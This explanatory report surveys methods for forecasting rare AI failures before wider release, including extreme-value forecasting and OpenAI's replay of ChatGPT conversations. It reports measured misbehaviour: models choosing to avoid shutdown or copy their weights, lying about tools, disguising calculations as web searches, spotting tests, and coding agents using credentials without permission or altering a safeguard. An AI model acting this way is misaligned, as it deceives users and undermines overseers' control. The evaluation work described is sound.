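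Using different language models doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

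The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and the same job description, 75% would get none. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the best-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from.

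These comparisons depend on how often independent models would agree. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models could agree more than a third of the time even if they had nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any finding of excessive agreement depends on this baseline and on which models and questions researchers compare. The 60% figure is good evidence that errors coincide, but weaker evidence about why they do.

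### When breadth and capability multiply

The effects of access and capability on risk may not be separate, even though a developer can widen access without changing the model. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. More people could then afford a program of that quality, which is the "access effect". Anyone who still spent $1,000 could get a better one, which is the "performance effect".

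Cheaper training produces an access effect and a performance effect together, but a developer releasing a model can choose between their equivalents. It can open the same model to more people, which is like an access effect, or give existing users a better model, which is like a performance effect. Whether wider access and better performance multiply each other's effect on risk depends on the harm.

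Suppose one user in 1,000 is a fraudster. A weaker model helps each fraudster steal an extra $1,000 a year, and a stronger model an extra $3,000. Suppose also that one user in 100,000 wants to black out a country's power grid. The weaker model doesn't help them, while the stronger one gives each a 50% chance of success.

| | 10,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fraud per year, weaker model | $10,000 | $1 million |
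| Extra fraud per year, stronger model | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Chance of a blackout, weaker model | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a blackout, stronger model | 5% | 99% |

For fraud, the effects of wider release and a stronger model multiply. A hundred times as many users means a hundred times as much fraud with either model. The stronger model triples fraud at either number of users, so making both changes increases it 300-fold. A developer that had measured fraud for the other three combinations of model and user base could correctly predict this one.

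The same method fails for the blackout. The developer could add any number of users to the weaker model without creating a risk of one. A hundredfold increase in users of the stronger model raises the chance of a blackout only twentyfold, because one successful attacker is enough to cause it. Another hundredfold increase would add less than one percentage point to that chance.

The risk of this kind of harm depends more on who gets access than on how many people do. Even the 5% figure assumes that would-be attackers are as common among the first 10,000 users as among the rest. If attackers are the most eager to get access, the small release could already carry most of the risk. If the developer vets its first users well, that release may carry almost none of it.

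Dependence on a model can make harm grow faster than the number of users. Imagine ten hospitals that each treat 100 patients a day and have room for 20 more. If only one hospital relies on the model, as in a pilot, and the model stops working, the other nine have room for all 100 of its patients. If five hospitals rely on it, their 500 patients compete for 100 places and 400 go untreated. If all ten do, all 1,000 patients go untreated.

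The effects of breadth and capability multiply if each user adds the same expected harm, regardless of who else uses the model, and if a better model increases that harm by the same factor for everyone. Fraud may come close to this while few fraudsters use the model. At a larger scale, they might start competing for the same victims, or banks might change their procedures.

Capability can also change how many users are dangerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk of cyberattacks as a combination of four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. Breadth affects the number of attackers, but capability can affect both that number and the chance of success. A better AI model lets people attempt attacks that they previously lacked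 the skill for, so it can increase the number of attackers even if the number of users stays the same. In that case, the stronger model in the table would have more than one fraudster per 1,000 users.

Murray and colleagues estimated these factors for nine kinds of attack. They used nine human experts for one kind and language models acting as experts for the other eight. No single factor accounted for most of the added risk across the nine. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Even so, the quantities that wider release affects most directly are among the hardest to estimate. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

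### How wide use can reduce harm

Wide use also reveals rare faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes one failure in ten million requests. The 20 firms in the pilot, which together make 20,000 requests a day, would encounter it about once every 500 days. The public, making 100 million requests a day, would encounter it about ten times a day, so the developer could learn of it almost immediately and fix it for everyone.

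But failures continue while the developer works on a repair. If the repair takes a week after the first report, the public would suffer about 70 more failures, while the firms would probably see none. The benefit of early discovery through wide use therefore outweighs the harm of the extra failures when failures are mild and repairs are quick. For a fault that could kill someone, 500 days without a failure might matter more than the early warning.

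Wide access helps defenders too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their most advanced models to find software weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. They warn that biotechnology, by contrast, may greatly favour attackers, since even a better model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse one.

Society can also change so that the same use of the same model does less harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and distinguishes it from staged release, which changes how widely a model spreads. The paper describes three points at which adaptation can reduce harm, using the example of a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails in order to break into a company's systems. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding staff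 contact details. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to recognise such emails. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, and a company might prepare by leaving false documents among the real ones on its servers.

Some adaptation can happen before a model reaches the public, and Bernardi and colleagues want governments and companies to plan for it. But people also adapt in response to harm that has already happened. The researchers cite Britain, where pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. If adaptation depends on experience, a very cautious release could delay it and leave users less prepared when wide access came.

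The case for adaptation rests mostly on examples like these. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out a method for measuring how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI, but a developer deciding how fast to widen access would need to know how quickly the harm per use falls. ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold in the year to June 2025, so adaptation would have had to cut the harm per message by 83% in that year to keep total harm from rising.

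## Laboratory forecasts from small samples of requests

The rule of three counts only failures, not near misses. Suppose a tester sends a model two harmful requests once each, and the model refuses both. It might always refuse the first but comply with the second once in 200 attempts. The requests look equally safe after one answer each, but the tester could find the difference by sending both many times.

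Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to forecast failures that would not appear in a small test. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the elicitation probability of each request in a small set. They then used the highest values to forecast the highest probability in a set up to about a thousand times larger.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest requests

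The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to its central theorem, as samples grow, the distribution of their maximum, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of curves, if it settles at all. When it settles into one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level in the upper tail falls in a nearly straight line as the level rises. A developer can therefore fit a line to the highest values in its sample and extend it to higher ones.

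For a set of m requests, the steps are as follows.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request, for example by sampling many answers and counting the share that are harmful.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −1.93 when p is one in 1,000, and 0.37 when p is a half.
3. Rank the scores. About i/m of all requests should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
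4. Call this share S, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b through the ten highest scores.
5. To forecast the highest score among n requests, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The riskiest request has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, which gives a score of −1.93. The tenth riskiest has a probability of one in 10,000, which gives −2.22. About one request in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth, so −2.22 is also the estimated score for the riskiest of 100 requests. The highest score therefore rises by 0.29 as the number of requests grows from 100 to 1,000, and extending the line adds another 0.29 for each further tenfold increase.

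| Number of requests | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −log p by a quarter, so −log p follows a power law. Jones and colleagues had expected something like this by analogy with training, where a model's average error also tends to follow a power law as developers use more computing. Drawing more requests is also a kind of search for a high probability. But they offered the analogy only as an intuition, so the case for the method depends on whether its forecasts are accurate.

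They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n requests, which is 2.1% for 100,000 requests in the example. Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the line in the example gives about one request in 6.6 million. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the n requests once:

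1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. In the example, the riskiest of the 100,000 requests has only a 2.1% chance of producing a harmful answer. But the forecast probabilities for the riskiest 1,000 add up to about 0.5 expected harmful answers, so the chance that at least one of them produces a harmful answer is about 40%.

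### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. It wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. The researchers measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them responded. They then divided the requests into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment, and checked whether each evaluation set predicted its deployment set.

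For most of the misuse forecasts, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because sampling many answers to every request would have taken too much computation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could calculate this without generating any answers. This method is precise, but it understates the chance of a harmful answer because a model can express the same information in many other sentences.

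The researchers compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the evaluation scores and so extrapolates mainly from typical requests. When they forecast worst-query risk for 90,000 requests from only 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all worst-query settings, 72% were that accurate. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

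The researchers reported average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors. An entry of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
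| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error of 47 in the first row means that the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These errors involved very small probabilities, but a developer with one evaluation set can't tell whether its own forecast is among the bad ones. The method doesn't give an error range, and Jones and colleagues list adding one as future work. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 requests reduced the average error for worst-query risk almost fivefold, but hardly improved the baseline.

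A smaller experiment sampled real answers instead of using the fixed sentence. The researchers sent 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled 100 or 500 answers to each, and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of the information. The average error for worst-query risk was only a factor of 1.5, but errors of several orders of magnitude were hardly possible, because 100 answers are too few to measure a probability much below 1%. In some trials, a deployment request had an elicitation probability above 50% although no evaluation request did. The forecast predicted this three-quarters of the time.

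Businesses that build products on a model give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, and some instructions may make it behave badly by accident. The tests of misaligned choices covered this risk rather than attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers then gave the model two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere. Here the elicitation probability is the chance that the model chooses that option.

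On single questions, the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. These tests resemble accidental failures in ordinary use more closely than the misuse tests do, but Jones and colleagues warn that a model's multiple-choice answers might not reflect what it does in open-ended conversations.

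They also used the forecasts to make a decision. A tester with a fixed budget could generate attacks with an expensive model or many more with a cheap one, and had to pick the option that would find the riskier request. The forecasts led to the correct choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

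### When the riskiest requests are missing

The Claude models in these tests date from 2024, and the longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in requests. When the 20 firms' model opens to the public, the number of requests it receives in six weeks grows 5,000-fold, which is beyond that range. Jones and colleagues think their line could extend to billions of requests, but they didn't test this because generating that many would have been too expensive.

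A more serious limit is that the evaluation and deployment requests came from the same source. The researchers suggest that developers could collect realistic requests from past use or a small beta test. They acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers may adapt to it, but they did not study either possibility.

In the invented example, suppose that one request in 50,000 in public use is an unfamiliar type of attack that succeeds half the time. The 1,000 evaluation requests have a 98% chance of containing none of these attacks, so the developer would probably fit the same line as before and forecast a worst-query risk of 2.1% for 100,000 requests. But those requests would contain about two of the attacks, and the true worst-query risk would be 50%.

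Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method could fail on requests from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the forecast was lower than the true worst case. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used a sample of 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

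Schwarzer and Niekum tested different models from Jones and colleagues, with different requests and a different type of harm. They avoided the dangerous-substance tests because repeating them would have meant releasing potentially hazardous material. Given these differences, their result doesn't show that the original figures were wrong, but it does show that a developer can't assume the forecasts will usually err on the safe side, as they did for Jones and colleagues.

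Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the errors come from. Chance variation in the highest evaluation scores tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high, at least when the forecast uses ten scores. This probably helps explain why the original forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. If the true tail curves away from a straight line, the forecast can err in either direction. If the evaluation set lacks a rare, risky kind of request, the forecast will tend to be too low. They also proved that two sources of requests can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and yet have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. A pilot whose requests look much like the public's could therefore give a very poor forecast of the public's worst case.

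No forecaster can recover information that the evaluation requests don't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead, training it so that its riskiest scores would lie closer to the forecast line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. However, a version of the training without safeguards improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak from 11% to over 50%. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error only about threefold. None of the models they trained had more than 8 billion parameters.

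### Measuring rare answers directly

Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence because repeated sampling took so much computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled five small open models repeatedly, collecting 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 answers, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5 7B had the same 1.6% rate when it gave only its most likely answer, but its rate over 10,000 answers was 64%, so two models that looked equally safe after one answer differed by 10 percentage points under repeated sampling.

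Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even a low error rate matters. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all safe. The lowest result, 18% for Olmo 3 7B, suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, at least with that model's answers.

To reduce the number of answers needed, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model would give them. This technique, called importance sampling, cut the number by a factor of 10 to 20. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers don't.

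The estimates that took less computation showed that the chance of eliciting a harmful answer can depend heavily on a request's exact wording. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A developer that tests one version of a request may therefore learn little about what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

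Forecasting worked better with many rewordings. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts matched the observed risk well. This was easier than forecasting risk in a public launch, because the larger part was only about twice the size of the smaller one and a random split would usually put versions of the same request in both.

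In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give excessively long answers, which waste computing power. They broke this rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a much longer one, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, then the chance of an extreme answer is one in 1,000. At each stage, they concentrated their sampling on prompts that had passed the previous threshold, so they needed as few as 200 evaluations. They note that OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations loses precision when failures are this rare.

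However, their prompts came from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into text, not from users. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often something happens in deployment. Their method addresses the rarity of failures but not the difference between test prompts and real ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a related paper from 2026, describes direct estimation and forecasting as complementary, because accurate elicitation probabilities could improve Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

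### Turning average failure rates into expected incidents

A developer can also use the average failure rate instead of the tail. For *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the independent researcher Keita Broadwater measured this rate with 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, across 18 categories of risk. Two of the models, Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, had scored almost the same when they answered each prompt three times, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater then collected 100 answers to each prompt from both models and calculated the expected number of failures in 100,000 answers.

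| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse clearly | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS had six times as many failures under the broadest definition as under the narrowest, mostly because 6% of its answers were gibberish. Gemma produced no gibberish, but 14% of its answers failed to refuse clearly. Gemma's failure rate was therefore 2.5 to 11.4 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on which answers count as failures. A company worried about helping criminals might count only harmful answers, while one running a customer helpline would probably care about gibberish too.

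The estimated failure rates are especially sensitive to how the judge, again a language model, applied the rule about refusals. It was told to count any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure unless the answer explicitly refused, even if it contained nothing dangerous. Broadwater checked 100 of the judge's labels by hand and recommended a further check focused on the boundary between refusals and failures. Jones and colleagues faced a similar choice when they decided whether to measure a fixed sentence, a single keyword or any answer containing the keyword.

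Multiplying an average failure rate is simpler than fitting a line to the riskiest requests, but it can't forecast a failure that the test never produced. Because Broadwater's 90 prompts all came from categories of risk, the totals describe 100,000 prompts of that kind rather than ordinary requests. If only one ordinary request in 1,000 were like them, and the rest caused no failures, Gemma would produce about 5 harmful answers in 100,000 requests, or about 20 failures under the broadest definition. To calculate a total for public use, a developer would need to know how often its users send such requests.

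## Forecasts checked against real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's record of ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

Their method, "deployment simulation", works as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model.
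2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model grade each reply against fixed descriptions of the known kinds.
5. Use the share of replies that show each kind as the forecast.
6. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

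For example, GPT-5.4 gave hateful replies to about 25 of every 100,000 replayed messages. After its release, the rate in real use was 39 in 100,000, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.6. This method measures an average rate and assumes that the next few weeks of conversations will resemble the last few, without extrapolating as the extreme-value forecasts do.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary safety and capability tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed ones.

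### The design of the study

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models that reason before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, over two weeks starting a week after its release.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 graded all the replies.

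For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, around the time of the release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered revised forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the outcomes the next day. So they couldn't fit the revised forecasts to the results, but OpenAI didn't have the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model.

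Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used difficult prompts, which are past messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these prompts for launch decisions. The other forecast assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### Successes and failures

A developer may first want to know which problems will get worse. The researchers compared how well the simulation and the difficult prompts predicted this for nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, 27 cases in all. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

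That comparison probably overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times out of 10. A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times, while coin tosses would be right 13.5 times on average. Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, for which the researchers hadn't seen the outcomes. The simulation was right about all four, and the difficult prompts about two.

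Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
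| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The forecast for help with violent crime was exact, and the one for lying about tools anticipated a threefold rise. But the rate of emotional dependence was forecast to fall slightly and instead rose 2.5-fold. Forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, so a developer that relied on them would have tended to underestimate harm.

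Over all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The median error of the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4 was about the same.

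The formal test had a similar result. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of incidents they later counted, and the simulation scored slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither forecast were really better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

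This scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight, so a few of them largely decided the result. The simulation's large loss on untrue statements almost cancelled its large gain on lying about tools. Its failure on disguised calculations accounted for most of the remaining difference. With only 20 behaviours, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

The simulation did better against the difficult prompts, but this result is fragile. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts registered in March, 0.006 with the revised forecasts, and 0.047 after the researchers corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse. They made that correction after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either alternative.

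### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. At the 100 million requests a day used in the earlier example, the developer would expect 1,700 incidents a day and get 35,200. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but an error of that size could matter a great deal if the behaviour were dangerous.

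A forecast can go wrong because users send different messages after the launch, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's normal working conditions. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the messages were the same as in real use, so any systematic difference in the rate had to come from the simulated conditions. The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's replies to messages from the GPT-5.2 period with its replies to messages from its own period, so that only the messages differed.

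The largest errors came mainly from the simulated conditions. If these had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software generated the replayed answers differently from ChatGPT's own system, a difference they say they have since corrected. This is fairly encouraging for the method, because a developer can fix its own software but can't control what people ask.

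Tools are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands in one task, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage being forecast. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

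Rates also vary while the model stays the same, and for the typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI may have caused some of it when it adjusted the models' standing instructions during those months. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. The same variation would affect a pilot, because a rate measured in one fortnight may not apply to the next, even with the same testers.

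### What the sample leaves out

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They also excluded OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and everyone who used the models through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The same exclusions applied before and after release, so even a perfect match would be no evidence about the excluded use. Someone planning a fraud might well choose a temporary chat or refuse to share data. Through the API, one customer's product can also reach many people whom the study never sampled.

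OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a failure at that rate would have occurred about 13,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but that can't help if the old conversations never prompt the failure.

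Replay can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replayed conversations would have found it before the launch. However, the researchers ran this search after the launch, and they describe the result as limited evidence based on one fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched the 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculated that this would rule out any new kind occurring in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The calculation assumes that the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times and that there are no more than ten new kinds to find. If the search does miss such cases, the true limit is higher.

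### Changing the model and changing the users

Deployment simulation estimates a new model's failure rates by assuming that the mix of users stays the same. That assumption broadly holds when a developer replaces one model with another, but not when the developer widens a pilot, which brings new users to the same model. A developer widening a pilot needs to know the new mix of users and the failure rates of groups that took no part in the pilot.

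In the example of the 20 firms, the developer could replay the firms' past requests through an improved model, forecast one failure in a million, upgrade the firms and find that the forecast was right. The developer would still have no warning that the failure rate would be higher after a public launch that brought in children, because none of the replayed requests came from a child.

OpenAI based its GPT-5.4 forecasts on a sample from the very large public it already had, so the results don't show that a few testers can predict how a wider public will behave. Changes in users' messages caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, but this reflects only a small change in how people used ChatGPT, from December and January to March. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden jump in what models can do, after which people might ask for quite different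 things.

Even with the same users, the method leaves out their reactions to the new model. It generates one reply and stops, so nobody answers the new model, grows attached to it or learns how to manipulate it. The earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran before its 2025 update to GPT-4o at least records how real people respond, which a simulation can't do.

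Replay may still let a company with a large existing product rely less on a pilot's small and unusual group of users. The company can run the new model on a sample of the public's past messages instead of guessing from 1,000 testers how the public would use it. A company launching its first product has no past messages to replay, and an established one has none from a country or age group it has never served. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some unforeseen failures will inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

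### Forecasts from a different group of users

In one part of the study, Williams and colleagues used a different group of users, replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and comparing the results with the rates in real ChatGPT use. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, with the much older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

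The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers replayed recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most forecasts were within a factor of three, which is encouraging because the people, the period and the product had all changed.

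Individual forecasts could be much less accurate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar comparison with five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecast and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the forecast was 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

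The errors were largest where use had changed most. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations (about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two messages from the user), while people now also give models long tasks that involve tools. For the six behaviours most closely tied to such tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for the eight honesty-related behaviours, which include these six. They presumably calculated the two figures differently, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

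As a substitute for a pilot, WildChat also probably resembles public use more closely than a test with invited professionals would. Anyone online could take part, and the sample contained 100,000 conversations. However, volunteers who know their chats will be published may avoid sensitive subjects, as testers might if they knew the developer was reading.

OpenAI has also sampled tasks from its own staff. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Examples included using a secret credential without permission and altering a safeguard to finish a job.

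OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company. It says that internal and external use differ too much for the result to measure external safety directly. This kind of difference, between the requests or users in a pilot and those in the wider release, is called distribution shift. Staged rollouts often start with a release to staff, which has the same weakness.

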